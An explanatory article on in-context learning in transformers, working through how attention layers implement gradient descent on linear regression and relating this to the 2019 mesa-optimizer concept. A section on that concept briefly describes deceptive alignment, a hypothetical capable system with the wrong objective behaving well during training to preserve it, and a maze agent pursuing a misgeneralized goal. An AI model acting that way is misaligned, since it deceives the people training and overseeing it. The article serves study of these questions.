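# In-context learning as gradient descent inside transformers, and whether it amounts to having goals

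## In-context learning, inner optimizers and internal objectives

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to get better at a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. The best-known case is large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A user types a few worked examples and then a new problem, and the model continues the pattern. Since 2022, researchers have studied a simpler version in small networks trained on toy problems, such as fitting a line to points. In some of these networks, the computation between input and output matches the steps of a standard optimization algorithm.

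That finding bears on a worry in AI safety that is a few years older, that training could leave an optimization process running inside a network, with an objective that no programmer wrote. Whether the optimization in these small networks is the kind safety researchers had in mind depends on exactly what the networks compute.

### Tokens, attention and the forward pass

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. It then uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

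A transformer's weights are the entries of the matrices that its layers multiply the vectors by. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The activations are the vectors themselves and everything else the network computes while processing an input, so they are new each time. GPT-3, the language model that made in-context learning famous in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

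Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 whose characteristic part is the attention layer. This is where information moves from one position in the text to another. For each position *t* the layer multiplies the vector there by three weight matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. It then takes the dot product of the query at *t* with the key at every position *j* up to *t*, and outputs an average of the values in which well-matched positions get larger shares:

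output_t = Σ_j a_tj · v_j, where a_tj = exp(q_t · k_j) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r)

The softmax turns the dot products into positive shares that add up to one. Working models first divide each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which keeps the values moderate. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets the query as a request, the key as an address and the value as the content stored there. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of the name "Franklin", which needs one set of associations in a text about DNA and another beside a kite and a $100 bill. Attention can supply either, because the result depends on which other words are present. The sum excludes positions after *t*, since otherwise a model in training could read the word it is supposed to predict.

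The shares a_tj are activations that change with every input, although the literature often calls them "attention weights". Each layer adds its result to the vector already in place, so a later layer can improve on what an earlier one computed. Much of the theory uses linear self-attention, which drops the softmax, so the output is the sum Σ_j (q_t · k_j) v_j.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the activations

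Take two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a model that consists of a line through the origin with slope w. The usual measure of how badly the line fits is the squared-error loss, here averaged over n examples and halved for convenience:

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)²

Gradient descent lowers this loss by moving w a small step against the slope of L, over and over:

w ← w − η · (1/n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) · x_i

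The number η sets the size of the step. Hanada compares the process to a ball on a dark hillside that is repeatedly allowed to roll a little and then stopped. With w starting at 0 and η at 0.2, w goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2, and the loss falls from 5 to 1.25 to about 0.31 over the first two steps. Fitting a line is an easy case because the loss has a single lowest point as long as the data determine a unique line. On a more complicated loss, the ball may stop in a local dip.

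Training a language model uses the same procedure at a much larger scale. The parameters are the model's billions of weights, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, summed over a large amount of text. The weights stop changing when training ends.

In-context learning happens after training. Hanada reproduces a GPT-3 prompt that contains three sentences in poor English, each followed by its correction, such as "I eated the purple berries" and "I ate the purple berries". A fourth poor sentence, which includes the words "in another project", is followed by an empty space for the correction. GPT-3 filled the space with the same sentence, changing "in another project" to "on another project". Researchers call this a few-shot prompt, and one that has only instructions a zero-shot prompt. Hanada remarks that "learning" has an unusual sense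 here, since none of GPT-3's 175 billion weights changed.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the effect of the examples on GPT-3 as priming, meaning that they lead the model to select the right background knowledge. That fits the grammar case well, because GPT-3 had learned English usage in training and needed only to identify the task. It fits less well when the prompt is "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → ?" and the next prompt is "1 → 5, 2 → 10, 3 → ?". A network that answers 6 and then 15, and does as well for slopes that were not in its training data, has to get the slope from the prompt. The weights are the same for both prompts, so the activations must hold the slope.

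A transformer can learn in context by keeping a provisional weight vector w among its activations and improving it from layer to layer by gradient descent, which a trained attention layer can carry out. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes the general hypothesis that training a transformer to predict the next token installs a gradient-based optimization algorithm in its forward pass. The algorithm fits a small temporary model to the sequence so far, and that model's parameters exist only in the network's activations. Good predictions alone can't confirm this hypothesis, because least squares has an exact solution that needs no iteration, and a network that approximated it would give nearly the same answers as one that ran many steps of gradient descent. Theorists also like linear regression as a test case because the right answers are known in advance,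 and Zhao notes that one can ask which of several textbook procedures a trained transformer emulates.

There are then two different losses. For the number prompts, a network's training loss is its error on the missing answer, averaged over a huge number of prompts. A temporary model would reduce the error on the examples in one prompt. Reducing that error usually helps lower the training loss too. But if the examples contain noise, fitting them perfectly can make the answer worse, which is why statisticians often use ridge regression, a variant of least squares that pulls the estimate towards zero.

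### The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer

Before the experiments, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function that the system represents explicitly. Gradient descent is an optimizer under this definition because it searches the possible weights of a network. A planning program that compares routes is also an optimizer.

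The definition depends on what algorithm a system runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. A network that classifies images generally runs no search either, even though training optimized it for low error.

A network could still meet the definition, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them. There are then two optimizers, the training process and the network it produced. Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta". Its objective is the mesa-objective. "Inner optimizer" and "inner objective" are plainer names for the process and its target. They warn that a mesa-optimizer is a network that implements an optimization process, and it need not contain a separate agent.

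Safety researchers cared because nobody specifies the inner objective. Training keeps whatever objective produced good results on the training data, and many objectives may do that. The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to solve mazes in which every door happens to be red. The agent is rewarded for reaching a door, but it would get the same reward if its objective were to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door. Watching it in the old mazes would not have revealed which objective it had, because both lead to the same moves there.

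Hubinger and colleagues use the term inner alignment for the task of closing the gap between the training loss and the inner objective. They also describe an earlier danger, that powerful optimization might appear in a system whose makers never intended it to optimize. In their extreme case, which they call deceptive alignment, a capable system with the wrong objective behaves well during training to keep that objective.

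It is unclear how much of this applies to a transformer that fits lines. *Risks from Learned Optimization* stated that the machine-learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and its main concern was optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. It also explicitly assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* borrowed the term for a process with a much narrower target. Some readers doubt that the term fits, because it is debatable whether repeating a fixed update rule counts as search. Even if it does, the danger of a mismatch between the inner objective and the training loss depends on what the objective is about. The line-fitting network already has such a mismatch, as the noisy examples showed, and the result is a somewhat worse guess at a number.

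### Objectives inside the network and goals about the world

One program fits a curve to a list of numbers by adjusting a slope until the squared error is as small as possible. Another sets a thermostat. Each evening it goes through the possible settings for the night, uses a model of the house to predict the bedroom temperature at seven and the heating bill, scores each setting, and sends the best one to the boiler.

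Most people would call both of these optimizers. The curve-fitting routine has an internal objective, defined entirely over numbers it already holds. If those numbers are readings from a broken sensor, it will fit them in the same way and still fully meet its objective. The planner has a world-directed goal. Its score represents the state of a bedroom, and it picks a setting because of what that setting should do to the bedroom. If the model of the house is wrong, the plan fails, even if it scored well.

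A thermostat is a useful third case. It acts on the room but compares no alternatives; it switches the heating on when the reading is too low. The essay *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the 2019 definition, separates two things that people call optimization. Selection means trying out options and keeping the best. Control means steering something along the single path that actually happens. A chess program does both, because it controls a real game by searching through imagined ones. A thermostat only controls, so the 2019 definition leaves it out. *Selection vs Control* questions that exclusion, arguing that systems become agent-like somewhere before they start to search. For the networks discussed here, the more pressing case is the opposite one, a system that selects but controls nothing.

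An objective that refers only to a system's inputs or internal states can still lead the system to act on the world. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts agents by whether their utility functions range over states of the environment, the agent's own internal states, its observations, or its actions. One of its examples is a video-game agent that values the sight of a high score. The objective covers only the agent's observations, but the agent has to act on the game to achieve it. An agent that values only its own happiness is in the same position. So to judge whether an objective is world-directed, one has to know whether the system selects its outputs for their effects, as well as what the objective refers to.

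That leaves three questions to put to every case:

1. What does the process search over?
2. From what does it compute the score?
3. Does it choose any output for its effect outside the network?

The curve-fitting routine searches over slopes and scores each one by how well it fits the data it was given. It does not choose actions to bring about an outcome in the world. The planner does, because it searches over thermostat settings and scores each one by its predicted effect on the house.

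The second question depends on whether the numbers used to compute a score represent something the output could change, since every score, including a planner's, is computed from numbers inside the machine. A line fitted to last year's temperatures describes the world in a sense, but the choice of slope can't change those temperatures.

The third question is whether the system selects its output based on what that output would cause. A forecast from a curve-fitting routine may move a market if traders rely on it, but the routine did not compare forecasts by how traders would respond. A rough test is to change what an output would cause, give the system this information, and see whether its choice changes. If the planner is told that the boiler now runs five degrees hot, it picks a lower setting. The curve-fitting routine has no input for that kind of information, and if someone enters it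 as another data point, the routine will just try to fit it.

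## One attention layer trained on linear regression

The simplest case is a single linear self-attention layer that has only linear functions to fit. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues worked out by hand which weights would make such a layer carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. They then trained a layer from small random weights, using a loss that measured only its error in predicting the missing answer. The trained layer matched the hand-built one closely enough that they called their trained networks mesa-optimizers. Theorists have since proved that, under certain assumptions, such a layer can do no better than one gradient step.

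### Moving the step from the weights to the data

Gradient descent changes a weight vector w and leaves the data alone. An attention layer does the reverse, since its weights are fixed and it can only change the vectors at each position. To connect the two, suppose a gradient step changes w by Δw. The error on example i is then

(w + Δw)·x_i − y_i = w·x_i − (y_i − Δw·x_i)

The right-hand side is the error that the old w makes on an example with the altered target y_i − Δw·x_i. So instead of updating the weights, one can keep them fixed and subtract Δw·x_i from each target, and the loss is the same. If w starts at 0, the altered target is the part of y_i that the model still doesn't explain after the step.

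Starting from w = 0, the gradient step is Δw = (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, so the target of example j changes by

−Δw·x_j = −(η/n) Σ_i (x_i·x_j) y_i

This is a sum with one term per example, each a dot product times a number, and linear self-attention computes a sum of the same form. The two sums are equal if the query at position j is x_j, the key at position i is x_i, the value at position i is −y_i, and the attention output is scaled by η/n.

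Proposition 1 of the paper gives weights that do this. Each example is one token (x_i, y_i), a single vector that joins the input and the target. The key and query matrices are identical, and they keep the input and zero out the target. The value matrix outputs zeros in the input part and the starting model's error, w₀·x_i − y_i, in the target part. This error is −y_i when w₀ is 0. The projection matrix multiplies the result by η/n. Adding the layer's output changes the token from (x_i, y_i) to (x_i, y_i − Δw·x_i).

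The token for the new problem holds the test input and a 0 in place of the target. The layer updates this token the same way as the others, so the 0 becomes −Δw·x_test. This is the updated model's prediction with its sign flipped, and a final multiplication by −1 gives the answer. The network never represents the updated slope Δw as a number, and Δw is present only through its effects on the targets and the test token.

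Other weights work too. The output depends only on the product of the key and query matrices and the product of the projection and value matrices, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves it unchanged. Any comparison with trained weights has to allow for these equivalent weights.

### The computation by hand

The examples are again (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the test input is 3, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2.

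Gradient descent starts at w = 0, where the slope of the loss is ½ · [(0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2] = −5. The step moves w to 0 + 0.2 · 5 = 1, and the prediction is 1 · 3 = 3.

In the attention layer, the example tokens are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the test token is (3, 0). The test token's query is 3, and the examples have keys 1 and 2 and values −2 and −4. The dot products of the query with the keys are 3 and 6, so the weighted sum of the values is 3·(−2) + 6·(−4) = −30. Multiplying by η/n = 0.1 gives −3, and flipping the sign gives the prediction, 3.

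The layer also updates the examples. The token (1, 2) becomes (1, 1) and (2, 4) becomes (2, 2), because a slope of 1 accounts for half of each target. A second layer with the same weights computes the values −1 and −2, so its sum for the test token is 3·(−1) + 6·(−2) = −15, or −1.5 after scaling. The test token's entry goes from −3 to −4.5. A second step of gradient descent takes w from 1 to 1.5, which also predicts 4.5.

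| | Slope w in gradient descent | Targets left in the two examples | Last entry of the test token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 1 and 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After two layers | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After three layers | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

The error halves with each layer. A learning rate of 0.4 would remove it in a single layer. The attention sum of −30 times 0.2 is −6, so the layer would give exactly 6. This works because the inputs 1 and 2 have an average square of 2.5, and 0.4 is 1/2.5. The same rate would work for any other prompt whose inputs have that average square.

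If all the inputs and outputs are tripled, the examples become (3, 6) and (6, 12) and the test input becomes 9. The true slope is still 2, so the right answer is 18. The slope of the loss at w = 0 is now −45, and a step with a learning rate of 0.4 moves w to 18. The layer therefore answers 18 × 9 = 162. The step raises its squared-error loss on the two examples from 45 to 2,880. Least squares would give a slope of 2 both before and after the tripling.

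The one-layer computation can also be described as kernel smoothing. The layer's output is a sum of the example targets, each weighted by the similarity of its input to the test input, measured by their dot product. Statisticians have used sums of this general type since the 1960s. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that one gradient step from zero gives the same formula. They argue that the equivalence holds only for a single layer, because further layers keep reducing the loss, which a single weighted sum of the targets doesn't describe. For one layer, both descriptions are equally accurate.

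### What training produced

Weights that implement a gradient step exist, but training will not necessarily find them. In the experiments, each task had its own hidden weight vector with ten entries, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The prompt contained ten examples. Each input was a list of ten numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and each target was the dot product of the hidden weights and the input, without noise. The training loss was the squared error on an eleventh input. Each training step used a batch of 2,048 new tasks, so the layer could not have memorized any.

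The researchers compared the trained layer with the hand-made layer, for which they picked the learning rate that gave the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks. They tested both layers on 10,000 validation tasks and repeated the training with five random seeds. The trained layer's loss fell to that of one gradient step and stayed there.

Equal loss doesn't show which algorithm the layer runs, so the more informative tests examined the layer's weights and its behavior, both on individual tasks and outside its training conditions.

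One test measured the prediction's sensitivity to each entry of the test input, meaning how much the prediction changes when that entry changes slightly. The prediction is linear in the test input, so these sensitivities are the temporary model's weights. The researchers could therefore compare, for each task, the linear model the trained layer had fitted with the model produced by one gradient step. The two weight vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the predictions were also nearly the same.

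The layer's loss did not change when the researchers averaged its trained weights with the hand-constructed ones, after correcting for the arbitrary scale between the two matrix products. Plots of the trained matrices give nearly direct evidence of the algorithm, because they show the same pattern as the construction. The product of keys and queries is close to a multiple of the identity matrix on the input entries and close to zero on the target entry.

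The researchers also tested the layer on inputs drawn from ranges between half and twice the width used in training, and in a separate run they scaled up the hidden weights. They also tried normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, which were not used in training. In every case the trained layer's loss tracked that of the hand-made gradient step, even where both got much worse. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this shared failure to the learning rate, which suits inputs between −1 and 1 but is too large for wider ones, as in the tripled example above. The failure is the most convincing result, because a layer that had learned to approximate exact least squares would not be expected to fail in that way.

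Finally, they applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained to be applied only once. The loss quickly diverged for both this layer and the hand-made one, because a learning rate that is best for one step is too large for many. With every update scaled by 0.75, both layers lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps. Other scales affected both similarly, though the hand-made layer was slightly more robust.

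The match between the trained layer and gradient descent has limits. With one attention head (a set of key, query and value matrices), some training runs made almost no progress for a long time before their loss suddenly dropped to that of gradient descent. Adding a second head removed the problem. The researchers also trained the layer on fixed sets of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tasks instead of new ones. It failed to match gradient descent when the set was very small, and agreed almost perfectly only above about 2,000 tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyses the same kind of layer with a finite number of training tasks, and treats that number, the length of the prompt and the size of the inputs as among the quantities that shape the result. A single softmax head could not match the gradient step, although *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*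 (2025) connects the training of softmax layers on very long prompts to that of linear ones.

### Why a gradient step is the best this layer can do

The experiments don't explain why training ends up at a gradient step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) answered this in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* by finding the weights that minimize the training loss of one linear attention layer. Those weights perform one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent from w = 0. Preconditioning means rescaling the gradient, here with a different step size for each direction of the input space, so that fewer steps are needed.

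Suppose the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with variance λ_j along direction j, and each prompt has n examples. Then the best step size along direction j is

1 / [ ((n + 1)/n) · λ_j + (1/n) · Σ_k λ_k ]

With many examples this is close to 1/λ_j, so the layer takes small steps where the inputs vary a lot and large steps where they vary little. The second term in the brackets makes every step smaller, which matters when there are few examples. Ahn and colleagues compare it to a regularizer, like the pull towards zero in ridge regression.

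With n = 2 and a single input direction with variance 2.5, the formula gives a best step size of 1/(3.75 + 1.25) = 0.2, even though 0.4 was perfect in the worked example. The inputs in that example, 1 and 2, happen to have an average square equal to the variance. Some other pairs drawn from the same distribution have a much larger average square, and a step size of 0.4 would overshoot badly on those. The layer has one step size for all prompts, and 0.2 gives a lower average loss than 0.4.

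If all d directions have variance 1, the step size is n/(n + d + 1) in every direction, and the optimum is plain gradient descent. Its squared error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) times that of always answering 0. For ten examples in ten dimensions, that fraction is 11/21, a little over half. Ten noise-free examples almost always determine ten weights exactly, so an ordinary equation solver would have no error. The trained layer does much worse than the solver, but its error is the lowest its architecture permits.

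The proof is short enough to sketch for the case where all variances are 1. Write z_i for the token (x_i, y_i) and G for the average over the examples of the matrix z_i z_iᵀ. The number that the layer writes into the test token is bᵀ G (a_1 x[1] + … + a_d x[d]), where x[j] is the j-th entry of the test input. The vector b is the last row of the matrix that produces the values, and a_j is the j-th column of the product of the key and query matrices. No other weights affect the answer. Because the entries of the test input are independent and average to zero, the training loss separates into one term for each entry:

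loss = Σ_j E[ (bᵀ G a_j + w_j)² ]

where w_j is the j-th hidden weight of the task. The sign is a plus because the prediction is the negative of what the layer writes.

The loss is not convex, because b and a_j multiply each other, so a point with zero slope might not be the minimum. But bᵀ G a_j depends on b and a_j only through the matrix b a_jᵀ, so Ahn and colleagues replace that matrix with an arbitrary matrix X_j. Each term of the loss is then the average square of a linear function of X_j, which is convex, so any point with zero slope is a minimum. Because the Gaussian is symmetric, nearly all the averages in the slope are zero, leaving one equation for one number. The best X_j has a single non-zero entry, −n/(n + d + 1), in the row for the target and the column for input j.

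An actual layer can reach the minimum loss found by allowing arbitrary matrices, because all d of the best matrices are compatible with the same b, a vector with a 1 in the target position and zeros elsewhere. That layer attains every separate minimum at once, so no choice of weights can do better. For unequal variances, the proof rotates the coordinates until the input directions are independent and repeats the argument with λ_j in place of 1.

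The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, hidden weights from a standard normal distribution, and targets without noise. It also assumes joined input-target tokens, no softmax, and a loss averaged over all possible tasks instead of a finite sample. The experiments described above used uniform inputs, so their setting is close to the theorem's but not identical.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) drops the assumption of noise-free targets and proves that *every* set of weights with the lowest loss performs one gradient step. With noise, the best predictor is ridge regression, and the training loss equals a constant plus the layer's average squared distance from the ridge solution. But ridge regression has to invert a matrix built from the inputs, and one linear attention layer can only compute simple sums of products, so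 one gradient step is the closest it can get. Noise in the targets makes the best step smaller. With unit variances and noise variance σ², working out the paper's formula gives a step size of n/(n + d + 1 + σ²).

They also proved a result that matters more for the question of where an inner objective comes from. They let the targets come from nonlinear functions, such as neural networks of any depth with random weights, provided that rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the function leaves the distribution of functions unchanged. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear least-squares loss, though the step size may differ. They attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using any more complex structure in the targets. So in this setting, the inner loss is the error of a linear fit even when the training loss rewards fitting nonlinear functions.

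### How training reaches the optimum, and what it carries along

In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that training one linear attention layer reaches a global minimum of the loss if the initial weights are small enough and have a particular block structure. The proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over all tasks. At that minimum, the layer's step sizes are the same as in the formula of Ahn and colleagues.

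The initial structure is restrictive because it keeps the two weight products balanced throughout training, and Zhang and colleagues leave other starting points as an open question. They also merge the key and query matrices into one. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites later work that found merged and separate matrices can follow markedly different paths during training. Stalled runs like those in the experiments are at least a reminder that real training can be slow.

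Zhang and colleagues then asked how the trained layer behaves on prompts unlike the training ones. It handles noisy targets and, given enough examples, a test input from a different distribution than the examples. It fails when the distribution of the example inputs changes. If the inputs and targets are c times larger, the predictions are about c² times too large, which is why tripling them in the earlier example turned 18 into 162. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer's algorithm is not ordinary least squares, even though the two give similar answers in some settings.

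Training on inputs with varying scales does not fix this. In their calculation, the variance of each input direction differs from prompt to prompt, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For very long prompts, the trained layer's prediction averages one third of the right answer. A single linear layer has one set of step sizes and cannot measure a prompt's scale and adjust them.

A layer trained on prompts of N examples also learns a step size suited to N examples, and keeps it when given a longer prompt. For one-dimensional inputs and N = 2, as in the worked example, the best step size is 1/(2λ). If the trained layer is given a million noise-free examples of a line with slope 2, drawn from the same distribution, it will estimate a slope of 1. More data can't help, because the small step size that suited two examples is fixed in the weights. In Zhang and colleagues' general bound,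 the error likewise shrinks as the test prompt grows but does not go to zero unless the training prompts were also long.

### What the layer optimizes, and over what

The process's options are the weight vectors of a linear model, each made up of ten numbers in the experiments. It starts at zero and takes one step, in a direction that the examples determine and with a step size that training fixed in advance. It does not try several weight vectors and keep the best one.

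The score is the squared error on the examples in the prompt, but the layer computes only the slope of that error at zero. The slope depends only on numbers in the prompt, so the layer would fit faulty measurements just as the curve-fitting routine does.

The layer computes its answer from the examples and the test input with a fixed formula. No term in the formula represents what would happen if the layer answered 3 instead of 6, and the layer, like the curve-fitting routine, has no input that could supply this information. So its outputs are not chosen for their effects outside the network.

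So the layer has an internal objective but no world-directed goal. Even "objective" needs some care, because the layer fails differently from the maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which skilfully reaches the wrong thing. When the inputs are tripled, the layer takes its usual step and multiplies its squared error by 64 on the examples it is supposed to fit. It has no mechanism for detecting that the loss went up.

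## Deeper networks on regression tasks

A single linear attention layer can only compute one sum of products, and the best it can do under that restriction is a gradient step. A network with several layers could learn to repeat the gradient step, use its early layers to prepare the data for the later ones, or reach the exact solution without using a gradient. Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention networks with two and five layers on their regression tasks. These networks did better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent.

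### GD++

The improvement comes from a part of each token that the one-layer construction left alone. That layer changed the target y_j and kept the input x_j. But it had already computed the dot product of x_j with every example input, and it can use the same dot products to change x_j too. If the value at position i also carries a multiple of x_i, the layer performs

x_j ← x_j − γ Σ_i (x_i·x_j) x_i

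The extra operation multiplies x_j by the matrix I − γXXᵀ, where the columns of X are the example inputs and γ sets the strength of the change. Von Oswald and colleagues call gradient descent with this operation GD++.

An example with two input entries shows why it helps. Suppose that in one prompt the entries are uncorrelated and their squares average 1 and 4. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the error along each direction by 1 − ηs, where s is that entry's average square, so no single rate removes the error along both. The best compromise is η = 0.4, which leaves 60% of the error along each direction (with its sign flipped along the second). Two such steps leave 36%.

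GD++ takes the same first step, but the layer also shrinks the inputs. If γ is 0.1 divided by the number of examples, the inputs shrink by a factor of 0.9 along the first direction and 0.6 along the second. This brings the average squares much closer together, at 0.81 and 1.44. A second step with a learning rate of 0.89 then leaves 28% of the error that remained after the first step, or about 17% of the original. The right answer stays the same because the layer transforms the test input in the same way as the examples.

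This is a form of preconditioning in which the inputs in the prompt determine how much each direction shrinks, whereas the one-layer network's step sizes were fixed in its weights. A single layer can't benefit from it because it computes its answer from the inputs as they were before it changed them. So the finding that one-layer networks run plain gradient descent is consistent with deeper ones running something better.

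The two-layer network was recurrent, applying the same weights twice. GD++ with one learning rate and one γ matched its loss, the linear model it fitted on each task, and its behaviour on inputs at scales not seen in training. Averaging the trained weights with hand-built GD++ weights again left the loss unchanged. The five-layer network had different weights in each layer, so matching it took ten parameters, a learning rate and a γ for each layer. The agreement was almost perfect, but averaging the weights raised the loss, and von Oswald and colleagues left finding a better way to compare the weights for future work.

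GD++ may fit the deeper networks too easily, since it was introduced because plain gradient descent did not describe them. This is somewhat concerning for the five-layer network, because ten adjustable numbers leave a lot of room to fit a curve and there is no direct evidence from its weights. It is less concerning for the two-layer network, because two numbers would be unlikely to reproduce its loss, its fitted models and its weights by accident.

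The match also gets worse as the networks become more like standard transformers. With softmax attention and layer normalization (an operation that rescales the vector at each position), the trained networks still resembled gradient descent, but only after slight changes to the architecture. The agreement was weaker than for the linear networks, and it was never exact. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings on linear networks to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and wrote that gradient descent might be one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning.

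### Sine waves and learned features

Linear functions are a narrow test. A standard transformer also contains MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), small nonlinear networks that process each position separately. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that an MLP followed by an attention layer can perform gradient descent on the loss

(1/2n) Σ_i (w·m(x_i) − y_i)²

where m(x) is a list of features that the MLP computes from x. The fit is still linear, but it is linear in the features. Waves of the form a·sin(x + φ) show what this buys. Each of them is a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, so a network whose MLP supplies those two features has only two numbers to find for each new wave.

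The experiment compared a transformer trained to fit sine waves from examples in its input with a control whose attention layer had hand-built weights that perform a gradient step, so training could change only the MLP. The control is a known kind of meta-learning, in which training optimizes features so that a single gradient step on the output weights gives a good fit. The two networks reached about the same loss, and their curves were similar both before and after the attention layer.

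The comparison is looser than in the linear case because the sensitivities of a nonlinear prediction change from point to point. Agreement between them at sampled points therefore gives only a local approximation of the function. Von Oswald and colleagues presented the result as a first demonstration.

The experiment also shows that the inner optimization handles only a small part of the problem. Training determined the features and stored them in the weights, and the attention layer only computes how to combine them. If a prompt contained a kind of curve that the features can't express, the network would still step towards a lower squared error using those same features.

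### Ridge regression, Bayesian prediction and Newton's method

Experiments on standard transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, have led to several other descriptions of how they learn in context. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained such networks on noise-free linear functions of 20 inputs. It compared them with least squares, with averaging over nearest neighbours, and with estimating the weights by averaging y_i x_i over the examples, which equals one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1. The trained transformer performed about as well as least squares, the best possible method on such data.

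In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues tested which textbook method best matches a transformer's individual predictions. Their main network had 16 layers and trained on eight-dimensional problems with 40 examples each. On noise-free data, its predictions were close to those of least squares and much further from those of one gradient step. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and least squares picks the shortest.

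When the targets were noisy, the best match changed to ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ·|w|² to the squared error. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), ridge regression gives a slope of 10/(5 + λ), which is 2 without a penalty and 1.67 with λ = 1. The λ that gives the lowest average error is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the hidden weights. When Akyürek and colleagues set that ratio to 1/4, the network's predictions differed from those of ridge regression with λ = 1/4 by an average squared distance of 0.000033. The distance from least squares was 0.0015, about 45 times as large. In all five settings they tried, the ridge penalty that best fitted the network was the optimal λ.

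Ridge regression with this penalty gives the Bayesian prediction for these tasks, the average of all possible answers weighted by how probable they are given the examples. Any large network that trains well should end up near this best possible prediction, so the match doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

Small networks are more informative, because they can't reach that optimum. In noise-free tests, networks with one layer came closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was still poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. But gradient descent and ridge regression are hard to tell apart, because gradient descent that stops early also leaves its estimate too close to zero. In the example from the previous section, three steps of gradient descent gave a slope of 1.75, the same as ridge regression with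 a λ of about 0.71.

Akyürek and colleagues also froze a transformer trained on four-dimensional problems and trained a second, small network, called a probe, to recover particular quantities from its activations. The probe could recover the sum Σ_i x_i y_i from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. That order makes sense because gradient descent and the exact solution both use the sum. Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, whereas hand-built constructions store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it to compute its answer.

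Newton's method is another candidate. Gradient descent removes a fixed fraction of the error at each step, whereas Newton's method squares the error once it is small. For a line through the origin, the least-squares slope is the average of x·y divided by the average of x², or 5/2.5 in the example. Repeating the rule z ← z(2 − 2.5z) finds 1/2.5 without division. Starting from z = 0.2, the slope 5z goes from 1 to 1.5, then 1.875, then 1.992. The shortfall, as a fraction of the correct slope, goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, while gradient descent only halved it at each step. A matrix version of the rule handles several dimensions using only sums and products.

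*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers improve from layer to layer at a second-order rate, faster than gradient descent. It tracks this by retraining the final readout at every layer, so that each depth gives its own prediction. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, saw something similar when they trained transformers of increasing depth. At first the error fell faster with depth than it would under gradient descent. The gains then shrank, and there was very little difference between 32 and 64 layers.

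### Least squares in closed form

A network that can divide doesn't need to iterate at all. For a line with an intercept, the least-squares prediction at a test input u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the example inputs and targets, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the targets. Attention supplies the sums and products, but the formula also needs a division by V. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, showed how layer normalization can do it, building on an idea of Akyürek and colleagues.

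The construction has two layers of linear attention. The first computes the averages and subtracts them from the examples. The second writes a four-entry vector at each position. Two entries are V and −V. The other two are C times the position's distance from x̄ and the negative of that, both scaled down until they are tiny. Layer normalization divides every entry by the standard deviation of the whole vector, which is almost exactly V/√2 because the tiny entries hardly affect it. The tiny entries are therefore divided by V, up to a known constant.

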